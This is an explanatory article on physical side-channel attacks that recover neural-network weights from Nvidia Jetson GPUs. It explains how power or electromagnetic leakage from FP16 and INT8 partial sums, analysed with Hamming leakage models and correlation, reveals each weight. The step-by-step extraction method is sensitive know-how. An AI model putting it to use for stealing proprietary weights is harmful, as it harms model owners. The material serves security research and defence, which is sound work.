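# How FP16 and INT8 convolution exposes neural-network weights through partial sums

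## Running sums, number formats and physical leakage

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts to make the answers accurate. Companies tend to treat weights as trade secrets because producing good ones takes data, expertise and a lot of computing time. But many companies also ship trained networks inside cameras, drones and cars, where they run on chips the buyer owns. Although the buyer cannot read the weights through any software interface, they can record the chip's power use, or the electromagnetic field around it, while the network runs.

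Both signals vary slightly with the data inside the chip. Engineers call this side-channel leakage, and since the 1990s they have used it to extract secret keys from smart cards. Under favourable conditions, the same approach can recover at least some of a neural network's weights. For networks that use the compact number formats FP16 and INT8, the attacks exploit leakage from the running total that the processor keeps while it adds up a convolution.

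### Convolution as a running sum

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across its input. At each position the processor multiplies every weight in the kernel by the input value underneath it and adds up the products. For a kernel with n weights the result is

c = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n

The processor then adds a constant called the bias and usually applies an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. A 3×3 kernel has nine weights for a greyscale image and 27 for a colour image with three channels.

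A dense layer uses the same formula without the sliding. Each output node has one weight for every input, so n can get large. In *BarraCUDA*, a study of weight extraction from Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked a dense layer with 784 inputs, and so 784 weights per node.

No processor instruction takes 784 pairs of numbers at once. The code works through the sum in steps, keeps the total so far in a register called the accumulator, and overwrites that register at each step. After step j the accumulator holds the partial sum

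s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j·x_j, starting from s_0 = 0

For example, with weights 3, −2 and 4 and inputs 5, 1 and 2, the accumulator goes from 0 to 15, then 13, then 21. Only 21 is the kernel's result, but the register also holds each intermediate value along the way.

Partial sums are much more useful to an attacker than the final result. Suppose each weight is an 8-bit integer with 256 possible values. The output of a nine-weight kernel depends on all nine weights at once, so guessing them together means testing 256^9 combinations, or about 4.7 × 10^21. The first partial sum, s_1, depends only on w_1, so the attacker has just 256 values to test. Once they know w_1, they can compute s_1 for any input, which leaves w_2 as the only unknown in s_2. Recovering all nine weights this way takes 2,304 guesses, and even the 784-weight node needs only 200,704. Horvath and colleagues target partial sums for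 this reason, and they call an attack on a layer's final results infeasible.

The attacker has to know the order in which the code adds the products and how many it adds per step. Nvidia's instructions handle two FP16 products in parallel or sum up to four INT8 products at once, so an INT8 partial sum can contain four unknown weights instead of one. The attacker must also recover the weights in sequence, as Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues point out in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026). Recovering each weight requires the ones before it in the kernel, and recovering each layer requires the layers before it, because their outputs are its inputs. An early wrong guess can therefore make later ones wrong.

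### FP16 and INT8

Developers usually train networks in 32-bit floating point, but inference (running the finished network) can use lower precision. Jap, Breier and colleagues (2024) explain in *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* that high-precision arithmetic needs more memory and bandwidth than phones and embedded boards can easily provide, while networks with 8-bit weights often reach comparable accuracy. Lower precision also makes inference faster.

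Quantisation converts numbers to a format with fewer bits. In the simplest version, the developer picks a scale factor and rounds each weight to the nearest whole multiple of it. With a scale factor of 0.005, a weight of 0.0153 becomes the integer 3, which stands for 0.015. This version spaces the available values evenly, while non-uniform versions put more of them where the weights cluster.

INT8 stores integers from −128 to 127 in two's complement, which represents −1 as all ones and counts down from there for lower numbers. For example, 3 is 00000011, −1 is 11111111 and −3 is 11111101. Negative numbers close to zero therefore have nearly all their bits set, which affects the signal. The sum needs more than 8 bits, so Nvidia's instruction keeps it in a 32-bit accumulator. When the sum changes from 1 to −1, 31 of those 32 bits flip.

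FP16 is closer to scientific notation. It has 1 sign bit, 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, and apart from zero, the very smallest numbers and a few special codes its value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × 1.fraction

The 1 before the point is implied, so the format does not store it. The number 3 is 1.5 × 2^1, so its exponent field holds 16 (10000 in binary) and its fraction field holds 1000000000. Doubling it to 6 raises the exponent field to 17 and leaves the fraction field unchanged.

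FP16 has only ten fraction bits, so it has to round many numbers. The closest FP16 value to 0.1, for example, is 0.0999755859375. The gap between neighbouring values, called a ULP (unit in the last place), grows with the size of the number. Qaiss and colleagues give it as 2^−10, or about 0.001, for numbers between 1 and 2, and 2^−7, or about 0.008, between 8 and 16, so adding 0.003 to 8 in FP16 still gives 8. A long FP16 sum can therefore round away the difference between two neighbouring weights, whereas INT8 products add up exactly as long as the accumulator does not overflow.

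An attacker guessing a weight has 256 candidates in INT8 and up to 65,536 in FP16, but normally narrows the FP16 candidates by assuming that weights are small.

### Why a register write produces a signal

Modern chips store each bit as a high or low voltage. Holding a bit takes very little power, but flipping it draws a burst of current, partly to charge the gate's capacitance and partly because the gate briefly short-circuits as it switches. Changing currents produce changing magnetic fields, so a probe near the chip can detect the burst too. A register write that flips twelve bits should produce a somewhat larger signal than one that flips three.

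The standard formula for this comes from cryptography. In 2004 three engineers at the smart-card company Gemplus, Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, wrote the power consumption W as

W = a·HD(D, R) + b

Here R is the old content of the register or bus and D is the new content. HD is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between the two. The constant a converts bit flips into measured signal, and b accounts for noise and the chip's other activity.

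If the old content is all zeros, every 1 in the new value is a flip, so the Hamming distance equals the new value's Hamming weight, the number of bits set to 1. This happens on buses that the chip clears between transfers. As a rule of thumb, the Hamming weight suits values sent over a bus, and the Hamming distance suits a register where a new value replaces an old one. In the example above, the accumulator went from 0 to 15 to 13 to 21. The Hamming weights of the three sums are 4, 3 and 3, and the Hamming distances are 4, 1 and 2.

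Either rule is a leakage model, meaning a way to predict the signal from a value the attacker has computed. Both are crude because they assume that every bit contributes equally and that a flip from 0 to 1 has the same effect on the signal as a flip back, which is not quite true of real hardware. Jap and colleagues also use a more flexible model that gives each bit its own coefficient. Still, the simpler models fit surprisingly well. Brier and colleagues often saw correlations between 60% and over 90% on the chips they tested. *Guess My Weight* (2026) reports newer measurements on neural-network arithmetic, taken during a 32-bit floating-point multiplication, in which the average signal falls almost linearly as the Hamming weight of the product rises. The model allows for this because a can be negative.

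How strong the correlation gets depends mostly on noise. For m random bits and noise with standard deviation σ, Brier and colleagues derive

ρ = a√m / √(m·a² + 4σ²)

(for positive a). With no noise the correlation is 1. On a GPU it can be tiny, because many threads run in parallel and all of them contribute to b. The attacker compensates by collecting more traces, each a recording of the signal during one inference. Two unrelated series of N numbers still correlate by roughly 1/√N by chance. A true correlation of 0.01 is therefore lost among chance correlations at 10,000 traces, but is five times their typical size at 250,000.

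If the attacker can predict only l of a register's m bits and the rest behave randomly, the correlation is multiplied by √(l/m). For example, when two FP16 sums share a 32-bit register, predicting one of them would give about 71% of the correlation that predicting both would give.

### Guessing a weight by correlation

Brier and colleagues called their method correlation power analysis. It works the same way on electromagnetic traces, and "correlation analysis" covers both here. The attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records a trace for each. For every candidate weight, they compute the partial sum it would have produced on each input and use the leakage model to turn that sum into a predicted signal. They then rank the candidates by the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the measurements (the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations).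 With enough traces, the true weight should rank first.

Researchers who know the true weight report its position in this list as the key rank. A key rank of 0 means the true weight is first, so the attack succeeded.

A small integer example shows how the attack works and where it fails. The true weight is 3, the previous sum is 0, and the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 5. The products are 3, 6, 9 and 15, or 11, 110, 1001 and 1111 in binary, with Hamming weights 2, 2, 2 and 4. In this example, the signal is noiseless and equals the Hamming weight. Candidate 1 predicts the sums 1, 2, 3 and 5, with Hamming weights 1, 1, 2 and 2. These correlate with the signal at 0.58, whereas the true weight would give 1. This rules out candidate 1, but a wrong guess can still correlate fairly well. The table adds two candidates and repeats the calculation with a previous sum of 1.

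| Candidate | Hamming weights, previous sum 0 | Correlation | Hamming weights, previous sum 1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 (true) | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.00 | 1, 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.17 | 2, 3, 1, 3 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.00 | 3, 3, 3, 5 | −0.52 |

With a previous sum of 0, candidate 6 ties with the true weight, 3. Doubling a binary integer shifts its bits one place to the left and adds a zero at the end, which leaves the number of ones unchanged. Every product of 6 is double the corresponding product of 3, so the predictions for the two agree on every input (assuming the accumulator has room for the shift). Among the INT8 candidates, 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 all tie, and collecting more traces would not separate them.

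A cleverer tie-break would not help either. When several candidates share the top correlation, Jap and colleagues pick the one whose predicted values lie closest to the observed ones. This can separate two predictions that differ by a constant, but the predictions for 3 and 6 are identical. The Hamming distance has the same problem on the first step, because the accumulator starts at zero and the distance therefore equals the Hamming weight.

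A previous sum of 1 makes the two candidates distinguishable. Their sums are now 1 + 3x and 1 + 6x, and neither is a shifted version of the other. The Hamming weights become 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3, 3, 3, 5, and the correlation for candidate 6 falls to −0.52. In a real kernel the previous sum also changes from input to input, so the doubling ambiguity is mainly a problem for the first weight.

The same pattern appears in hardware. In *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators* (2021), Li, Tiwari and Orshansky studied multiply-accumulate circuits and used the term aliasing for wrong guesses whose predictions resemble the right one's. Guesses for the first weight in a chain aliased heavily, while guesses for the second did not. Because the second sum includes the first product, an attacker can keep several candidates for the first weight and test them together with guesses for the second. Only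 the correct combination correlates well at the second sum.

In FP16 the tie becomes a near-tie. Doubling a value keeps its fraction bits but adds 1 to its exponent field, which slightly changes the number of set bits. Repeating the example in FP16 with a previous sum of 0 gives Hamming weights of 2, 3, 3 and 5 for the true weight 3, and 3, 3, 4 and 6 for candidate 6. The correlation between the two sequences is 0.94. An attacker with noiseless measurements can tell them apart, but with a noisy signal, separating 0.94 from 1 would take many traces. Qaiss and colleagues accordingly list the exponent of a kernel's first weight among the things that are hard to determine by correlation analysis.

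### From cipher keys to weights

For over a decade people mostly used this method on ciphers. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018; USENIX Security 2019) applied it to 32-bit floating-point neural networks on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit Atmel ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. After each multiplication, the Atmel chip wrote the product back to memory one byte at a time, over a bus it had first cleared to zeros, so the Hamming weight was the natural leakage model. The researchers used 1,000 traces per experiment, with known random inputs between −1 and 1. They assumed that the weights lay between −5 and 5 and tested candidates in steps of 0.01.

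In one of their near misses, the attack returned 0.890625 for a true weight of 0.89. A network with that weight would behave almost identically, whereas a cipher key with one wrong bit is useless. Batina and colleagues argue that this tolerance for error can make weights an easier target than keys. It is harder to say whether that holds for whole networks, because small errors and FP16 rounding interact over many layers.

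The earlier attacks targeted the individual product x·w, which the microcontroller stored separately. GPUs use a fused multiply-add for FP16, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once, so only the new total reaches the accumulator. Because the product is not stored separately, the later attacks on GPUs predict the partial sum instead.

### What the attacker needs

Most of these attacks make the same assumptions. The attacker has physical access to the device and can open it to measure close to the chip, but does not tamper with the computation or exploit a software bug. They know the network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. They also know the inputs, which must vary between traces because a constant input would give a constant prediction, with nothing to correlate.

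Physical access is a reasonable assumption for a camera or drone that anyone can buy, but much less so for a server in someone else's building. It is also reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the architecture, because many products use published designs and side channels can reveal the rest. Batina and colleagues counted the neurons of a small network from a trace. They could also identify activation functions by their running time, since ReLU averaged about 6 microseconds on their chip and softmax about 814.

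The attacker knows the first layer's inputs because they supply them. For any deeper layer, they must compute the inputs from the weights they have already recovered, so knowing those inputs assumes that the earlier recovery succeeded. Horvath and colleagues assume slightly more for INT8, where the attacker may also need to choose the inputs, for instance by setting some to zero, to limit how many unknown weights enter each sum.

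Horvath and colleagues also assume the attacker has a second, identical device and can load their own weights onto it. This lets the attacker find out in advance when a given weight affects the signal. Without the second device, the attacker could search through all the possible intermediate values, which the team considers feasible but slow.

The tool for this is the fixed-versus-random leakage test. It goes back to Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, which the company Cryptography Research presented at a workshop of the US standards institute NIST in 2011. They wanted a check that a testing lab could run on an encryption device without having to carry out every known attack. In the version for neural networks, one set of traces comes from runs in which the target weight has a fixed value, and the other from runs in which it takes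 a new random value each time. Everything else, including the input, stays the same. At each moment in the trace the tester then computes Welch's t, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups have equal size or equal variance:

t = (mean_A − mean_B) / √(S_A²/N_A + S_B²/N_B)

S is the standard deviation within a group and N is the number of traces in it. If the weight has no effect on the signal at that moment, t should stay near zero. The usual threshold is ±4.5, and Goodwill and colleagues put the confidence above 99.999% for their basic fixed-versus-random comparison with more than 5,000 traces. In their trials, t reached 74.9 for an unprotected smart card running the AES cipher but did not exceed 3.94 for a device running a protected version.

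Because traces are long, a few samples can cross even a strict threshold by chance. The FP16 traces of Horvath and colleagues had 400,000 samples each, and if the samples were independent, about three of them would cross 4.5 by chance. To guard against this, Goodwill and colleagues run the test on two separate data sets and count a crossing only if it occurs at the same moment and in the same direction in both.

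The t-test has become popular partly because it requires little knowledge of the device. Schneider and Moradi (2015), in *Leakage Assessment Methodology*, describe it as a candidate for the standard procedure that evaluation labs were looking for, and note that it makes the evaluation less dependent on the underlying hardware. But it does not give the weight's value, and it can detect differences that correlation analysis cannot exploit. Horvath and colleagues therefore checked a few weights by correlating the traces with the actual Hamming distance between successive partial sums, and in each case the correlation confirmed the t-test result.

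## FP16 convolution with paired fused multiply-adds on the Jetson Nano

The Jetson Nano is a small Nvidia computer board for robots, cameras and similar devices. Horvath and colleagues recovered FP16 weights from its GPU with an attack called BarraCUDA, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. As far as they know, nobody had recovered a network's weights from a GPU through a physical side channel before. Earlier attacks on GPUs had recovered only the network's architecture. The attacks that did recover weights targeted microcontrollers and reprogrammable chips with published clock speeds between 20 and 320 MHz, while the Jetson Nano's GPU ran at 920 MHz and executed many threads at once. Nvidia acknowledged the findings when the team reported them, and recommended that users follow its guidelines on preventing physical access and information leakage.

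BarraCUDA has three steps. First, the attacker works out from the compiled code which partial sums the GPU computes and in what order. They then use the fixed-versus-random test on their second device to find when each weight leaks. Finally, they run a correlation analysis on those points in the victim's traces, one weight at a time. The last two steps work for other number formats with few changes, but the first depends heavily on FP16 and on how Nvidia's software handles it.

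### What the compiled code does

The Jetson Nano ran its networks through TensorRT, Nvidia's framework for fast inference. TensorRT times several implementations of each kind of layer and keeps the fastest. The order of the additions can therefore change with the size of the layer or the model of GPU, so an attacker has to check each layer separately. Horvath and colleagues did not have access to the source code, so they disassembled the compiled programs and read the machine instructions.

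Every convolution they looked at had the same three blocks:

1. The first block sets up 64 accumulator registers, named R0 to R63, which start at zero. The registers from R64 upwards hold weights and inputs.
2. The second block loads weights and inputs and adds up their products, using an instruction called HFMA2. It repeats as often as the kernel size and other settings require.
3. The third block finishes the sums, adds the bias and applies ReLU.

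HFMA2 performs two FP16 fused multiply-adds side by side. All the registers are 32 bits wide, so each one has room for two FP16 numbers, one in each half. These halves are called lanes. A typical instruction from the disassembled code is

HFMA2 R0, R94, R109, R0

The GPU multiplies the lower halves of R94 and R109 and adds the product to the lower half of R0. It does the same with the upper halves, then writes both results to R0. Pairing the numbers makes the computation faster. NVIDIA says that on the Tesla P100, a larger GPU, HFMA2 runs at the same rate as a 32-bit multiply-add, so each instruction does two multiply-adds in the time of one.

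In this code, the two lanes hold sums for two different input channels. For example, a 3×3 kernel with two input channels has 18 weights, which nine HFMA2 instructions can process. Each lane ends up with the sum of nine products, and the GPU adds the two lanes only in the third block.

The table shows one HFMA2 with made-up values. The codes starting with 0x are the 16-bit patterns in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits.

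| Lane | Old sum | Weight × input | New sum | Bits that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.5 (0x3800) | −0.25 × 1 | 0.25 (0x3400) | 2 |
| Lower | 1.0 (0x3C00) | 0.5 × 0.5 | 1.25 (0x3D00) | 1 |

The whole register changes from 0x38003C00 to 0x34003D00, flipping three bits. No carry passes between the lanes, so the lower lane's new sum depends only on its old sum, its input and one new weight. An attacker who knows the old sum and the input can therefore guess that weight without knowing anything about the upper lane. The upper lane's two bit flips still add noise to the probe's measurement.

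The instruction uses R0 as both the old sum and the destination, and in every case the team saw, the new sum overwrote the old one. The Hamming distance between the two sums is therefore the natural leakage model. If the code had written each new sum to a different register, the attacker would have needed to know what that register held before.

The two lanes also limit how far an error spreads. A wrong weight in the lower lane distorts later sums in that lane but doesn't affect the upper lane until the GPU combines them. The attacker therefore recovers each kernel's weights in two shorter chains instead of one long one.

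### One update in bits

Take the lower lane again, where the true weight and the input are both 0.5. The product is 0.25 and the sum goes from 1.0 to 1.25:

- 1.0 is 0 01111 0000000000, or 0x3C00
- 1.25 is 0 01111 0100000000, or 0x3D00

Only one fraction bit changes, so the Hamming distance is 1. If the attacker tests the candidate 0.75, the predicted sum is 1.375, or 0x3D80, which differs from 0x3C00 in two bits. The candidate −0.5 gives a predicted sum of 0.75, or 0x3A00, which also differs from 0x3C00 in two bits, one in the exponent and one in the fraction. One observation therefore can't distinguish 0.75 from −0.5. It also can't confirm the true weight, because the candidates 0.25 and 1 give a predicted distance of 1 too.

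More inputs break these ties. The next table gives the new sum and the Hamming distance for four inputs, with the old sum held at 1.0. The last row gives the correlation with a noiseless signal.

| Input | True weight 0.5 | Candidate 0.75 | Candidate −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25, distance 1 | 1.375, distance 2 | 0.75, distance 2 |
| 1 | 1.5, distance 1 | 1.75, distance 2 | 0.5, distance 1 |
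| 1.5 | 1.75, distance 2 | 2.125, distance 6 | 0.25, distance 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.75, distance 2 | 0.625, distance 2 | 1.25, distance 1 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.58 | −0.58 |

The 6 in the third row comes from the exponent. When a sum passes 2, its exponent field changes from 01111 to 10000, which flips all five bits. Jumps like this help the attacker because candidates whose sums cross a power of two on different inputs lead to very different predictions.

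But inputs that are all powers of two can fail to separate the true weight from a wrong candidate. With inputs of 0.5, 1 and 2, the predicted distances are 1, 1 and 5 for the true weight and 2, 2 and 6 for 0.75. The second series is the first plus one, and adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, so the two candidates tie. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent (except for very small or very large numbers), so each candidate's products all have the same fraction bits. Random inputs rarely have this problem.

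The attacker also has to copy the GPU's rounding exactly. The Rust programming language's documentation describes the paired FP16 operation on Nvidia GPUs as a fused multiply-add that rounds to the nearest value, with ties going to the even one. If the attacker's software rounds the product first and then rounds the sum, it will sometimes produce the neighbouring FP16 value. This tiny numerical error may cause a much larger error in the predicted signal, because neighbouring values can differ in many bits. For example, 0x3BFF, the largest FP16 value below 1, differs from 0x3C00, which represents 1, in 11 of its 16 bits.

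### Counting the candidates

Like Batina and colleagues, Horvath and colleagues test only weights between −5 and 5. Most weights fall within this range in the large trained networks they checked, including a version of their target network trained on ImageNet photographs.

The candidates are the FP16 codes for values from −5 to 5. FP16 has 1,024 values for each power of two, so the range from 2^−14 up to but not including 4 covers 16 powers of two and contains 16,384 values. Zero and the positive values below 2^−14 add 1,024. Values from 4 to 5 are 2^−8 apart, which adds 257, counting both ends. That makes 17,665 non-negative codes, from 0x0000 to 0x4500. Each has a negative counterpart, including zero, because FP16 encodes 0 and −0 separately. The total is 35,330 candidates, or about 15.1 bits.

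Horvath and colleagues give 35,330 in describing the experiment but 35,530 in describing their software, where they also give half the number as 17,765. The correct half is 17,665, so one wrong digit probably explains the discrepancy, which has no practical effect on the attack.

Limiting the range removes only 46% of the 65,536 possible 16-bit patterns, which reduces the search by less than one bit. Floating-point values are concentrated near zero, so nearly 30% of the remaining candidates have a magnitude below 0.001, and narrowing the range to between −1 and 1 would still leave 30,722 candidates. Batina and colleagues used only about a thousand evenly spaced candidates, which was enough to approximate a weight but not to recover its exact bits.

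### One thread among many

The example so far has followed a single accumulator, but a GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose threads all execute the same instruction together. One HFMA2 therefore updates 32 accumulators at once, which hold 64 partial sums in 1,024 bits of register. The Jetson Nano's GPU can issue instructions to four warps at the same time.

In slides for a hardware-security conference in May 2024, Horvath and colleagues compared several ways to model this:

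| What the attacker predicts | Bits to guess | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| One weight in one thread | 16 | Simple, needs few of the inputs, probably not the best model |
| One weight in several threads that share it | 16 | Possibly better, but the attacker must know how the threads load their inputs |
| Two weights in one thread | 32 | Definitely better than one weight in one thread |

They used the simplest option, which lowers the correlation. If the attacker predicts 16 of 1,024 bits and the rest behave randomly, then by the formula from Brier and colleagues the correlation is √(16/1024), or one eighth, of what a perfect model of the warp would give. With four warps it is one sixteenth. These fractions are only a rough guide, because the threads share weights and their sums are not independent.

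Guessing two weights at once would let the attacker predict both lanes of a register and, under the same assumption, roughly halve the number of traces, but it would also raise the number of candidates from 35,330 to about 1.25 billion. It makes sense that the team preferred to collect more traces. Using more of the threads seems better because it adds no unknown weights. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) later did this and reported more efficient attacks than BarraCUDA's, which had modelled a single thread and covered only the GPU's general-purpose cores.

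### The weights they recovered

Horvath and colleagues attacked the first two convolutional layers of a variation on EfficientNet-B0, an image-classification network with millions of parameters. They gave the network random weights and ran it on one random input at a time. They didn't need to choose the inputs carefully because each partial sum contains only one new weight. They also needed only one set of traces, because every weight affects some part of the same recordings.

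Collecting the traces took 10 days, and aligning them in time took another one or two. The correlation analysis then took about six minutes per weight, comparing every candidate with 32 points in each trace. With 20 million traces, the most any parameter needed, that is about 23 trillion comparisons per weight. The team wrote its own GPU software for this analysis. It was at least five times as fast as an existing tool on a 16-core desktop processor, and typically ten times as fast with millions of traces.

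In their summary table, Horvath and colleagues count 9,564 extracted parameters from the two layers. They plot the results for only a few of them:

| Layer | Position in kernel | True value | Leakage model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Third weight | 0.8223 | Hamming weight |
| First | Ninth weight | −0.7705 | Hamming distance |
| Second | Second weight | −0.5137 | Not specified |
| Second | Third weight | −0.6406 | Not specified |

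In all four cases, the true weight reached key rank 0, but the number of traces varied a lot. In the 2024 slides, the plot for the third weight of the first layer ends at 2 million traces, while the plot for a weight in a smaller test network uses 7 million.

Both the Hamming weight and Hamming distance models worked, although the Hamming distance took longer to start converging in the example that Horvath and colleagues plotted. This is a little surprising for a register that the code overwrites at every step. They suggest that more than one component is leaking. For instance, a partial sum might also travel over a bus, where the Hamming weight usually fits better.

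Horvath and colleagues don't break down their count of 9,564 parameters, which makes it hard to interpret. They describe the experiment as extracting "a kernel" from the first two layers, which would be far fewer parameters. Qaiss and colleagues, whose team includes three of the BarraCUDA researchers, later simulated the experiment with 864 weights in the first layer and 288 in the second, or 1,152 in total. The modified network may have had a larger second layer than the simulated one. At six minutes each, 9,564 parameters would take one GPU about 40 days, though the work is easy to split across several.

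More importantly, Qaiss and colleagues say that BarraCUDA used the true values of all earlier weights when it guessed the next one. A real attacker has only their own earlier guesses. The experiment therefore tests whether each weight leaks enough to be identified when all the earlier weights are correct, which is easier than recovering a whole kernel from scratch.

The simulation also gives some idea of why the attack needed so many traces. Qaiss and colleagues could not directly determine the noise level from the original data, so they varied the simulated noise until their results matched BarraCUDA's. This happened at a standard deviation of 850, on a scale where one bit flip counts as 1. With 12.24 million simulated traces, they exactly recovered 85.76% of the weights in the first layer and 76.39% in the second.

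Putting this noise level into the formula from Brier and colleagues, with 16 random bits, gives a correlation of about 0.0024. Chance correlations at 12.24 million traces are typically around 0.0003, so the true weight stands out clearly from candidates that have nothing to do with it. The trouble comes from candidates that predict nearly the same signal. Suppose a wrong candidate's predictions have a correlation of r with the true weight's predictions. For small correlations ρ and many traces N, the true weight's lead over it, measured in standard deviations, is roughly

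z = ρ·√(N(1 − r)/2)

With r = 0.9, this gives a lead of only 1.8 standard deviations at 12.24 million traces, so a wrong candidate will sometimes rank first. At 20 million traces, the lead is 2.4 standard deviations. The closest wrong candidates are usually the FP16 values right next to the true weight, which often give the same partial sum after rounding.

### How the bias leaks

After the convolution block, each accumulator holds two FP16 sums. The third block adds them, adds the kernel's bias and applies ReLU, all in half precision. In the earlier example, the lanes hold 0.25 and 1.25, which add up to 1.5 (0x3E00). Adding a bias of 0.25 gives 1.75 (0x3F00), which differs from 0x3E00 in one bit.

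The attack on the bias works like the attack on a weight. Horvath and colleagues predict the Hamming distance between the sum before the bias is added and the sum after, so the bias is the only unknown. The bias is also an FP16 number, so it has no more possible values than a weight. It is the same in every inference, but the sum it is added to changes with the input, which gives the attacker the variation they need. Predicting the sum before ReLU also helps, because ReLU would erase the differences between negative results.

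The attacker must know the whole finished sum before doing any of this, so they must first recover every weight in the kernel, in both lanes. Errors from the two separate chains therefore combine at this step. One of the defences Horvath and colleagues propose is to put the bias into the accumulator at the start instead, which would force the attacker to guess the bias together with the first weight.

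The convolutional layers in EfficientNet-B0 have no biases, so the team added some to the first layer to test them. The true value of the bias they plotted reached key rank 0 within 5 million traces. The bias also showed up more clearly than the weights in the fixed-versus-random test. With 30,000 traces, the first weight only just passed the threshold of 4.5. The bias test used 37,000 traces, and the axis of its plot in the slides goes up to 40. The team doesn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that all threads working on a kernel add the same bias, whereas they multiply each weight by different inputs.

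### Whole networks and trained weights

Horvath and colleagues say that going from two layers to the full model would need more computing power than they had, but that a well-funded company or state could manage it. In their slides, they estimate that a network with 5 million weights would cost $50,000 to $60,000 to extract, at five GPU minutes per weight. That is about 417,000 GPU hours, or almost 48 years on a single card, so the estimate implies renting cards at 12 to 14 cents an hour. It also assumes that deeper layers need no more traces than the first two, which Horvath and colleagues expected but Qaiss and colleagues dispute.

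The experiment also did not recover any trained weights, which are what a thief would want. Qaiss and colleagues report drawing random weights uniformly from between −5 and 5. About 80% of such weights have a magnitude above 1, yet all four plotted weights have a magnitude below 1. Four weights picked at random would all be that small about once in 600 times. The team may not have picked the plotted weights at random, or may have used a narrower range for some runs.

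Large weights are probably easier to recover because they change the partial sum more, so FP16 rounding is less likely to erase the change. Qaiss and colleagues also ran their simulation on a trained EfficientNet-B0, with natural images as inputs and the same noise and number of traces as before, and recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly. But this time they also used the attack's earlier guesses instead of the true weights, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 85.76% comes from the trained weights and how much from accumulated errors.

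## INT8 convolution with four-way dot products on the Jetson Orin Nano

Horvath and colleagues also attacked INT8 networks on a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano. Recovering an INT8 weight took 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most, whereas some FP16 parameters needed 20 million. The INT8 counts were lower even though the Orin Nano's GPU has 1,024 general-purpose cores, compared with 128 on the Jetson Nano, which could make its signal noisier. The bigger obstacle was that one INT8 instruction can add four products to the accumulator before writing the total, and guessing four weights at once required more computing power than the team had. They recovered weights from one convolutional layer and from a separate dense layer, but no biases.

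### Four products per write

The INT8 code has the same three blocks as the FP16 code, but its second block uses an instruction called IDP.4A. A line from the disassembled program reads

IDP.4A.S8.S8 R62, R71, R83, R62

R71 and R83 each hold four signed 8-bit numbers, with weights in one register and inputs in the other. R62, the accumulator, holds a signed 32-bit integer. The GPU multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the four products to the value in R62 and writes the new sum back to R62. As in FP16, the new sum overwrote the old one in every case the team saw, so the Hamming distance between the two is again a natural leakage model.

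Nvidia's documentation confirms this. *CUDA Binary Utilities* lists the machine instruction with only a short description, "Integer Dot Product and Accumulate". The full definition is in *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 8.8*, the manual for an intermediate language that Nvidia's tools translate into machine code, where the instruction is called dp4a. The definition starts with the old sum, extends each 8-bit number to full width and adds the four products in turn. The order of addition doesn't affect an integer total, and the definition's only output is the finished total.

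Here is one instruction with made-up values:

| Position | Weight | Input | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | −8 |
| 3 | 5 | −3 | −15 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | | | 14 |

If the accumulator held 100 before, it now holds 114, so three of its bits have flipped. It never holds 130, the sum after adding only the first product, so the attacker can't check the first weight before moving on to the second.

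Many other weights would have given the same result. With these inputs, the weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2) also add 14. The four products can add up to only 6,115 different totals, while there are about 4.3 billion possible groups of four INT8 weights, or roughly 700,000 per total on average. Other inputs would separate these groups, but the attacker still has to test them all.

If the inputs are instead (10, 0, 0, 0), the instruction adds 30. That amount depends only on the first weight, because the GPU multiplies the other three by zero.

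### Exact sums

The product of two INT8 numbers is an integer between −16,256 and 16,384, and the GPU adds these products without rounding. Each instruction adds four products, so it changes the sum by at most 4 × 16,384, or 65,536. The accumulator can hold numbers up to 2,147,483,647, so a sum that starts at zero can't overflow within 32,767 instructions, which is enough for 131,068 weights. Real layers are usually much smaller. A dense node with 784 inputs needs 196 instructions, and its sum can't exceed about 12.8 million.

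In INT8 convolution, two different weights always give different sums for any non-zero input, no matter how large the sum already is. FP16 rounding can make neighbouring candidate weights indistinguishable as the sum grows, but in INT8, adding 3 to 1,000,000 gives 1,000,003 and adding 4 gives 1,000,004.

Different sums can still give the same signal because the Hamming distance between two 32-bit numbers has only 33 possible values. On any single input, some of the 256 candidates for a weight must therefore predict the same distance. The attacker needs varied inputs to tell these candidates apart, and the doubling ambiguity still affects the first weight in a kernel.

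Because integer accumulation is exact, the attacker's errors also persist. If the attacker guesses 4 when the true weight is 3, every later predicted sum is off by exactly the input value. FP16 rounding would sometimes erase an error that small. But a persistent error should lower the correlations for the following weights, which might warn the attacker of the mistake.

### When the sum changes sign

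Two's complement makes some updates much more visible than others. Going from 3 to 5 flips two bits, but going from 3 to −2 flips 31:

- 3 is 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000011
- 5 is 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000101
- −2 is 11111111 11111111 11111111 11111110

When a sum is small, most of the accumulator's 32 bits are copies of the sign bit, so they all flip when the sum crosses zero. The Hamming weight also jumps, from 2 to 31 in this example.

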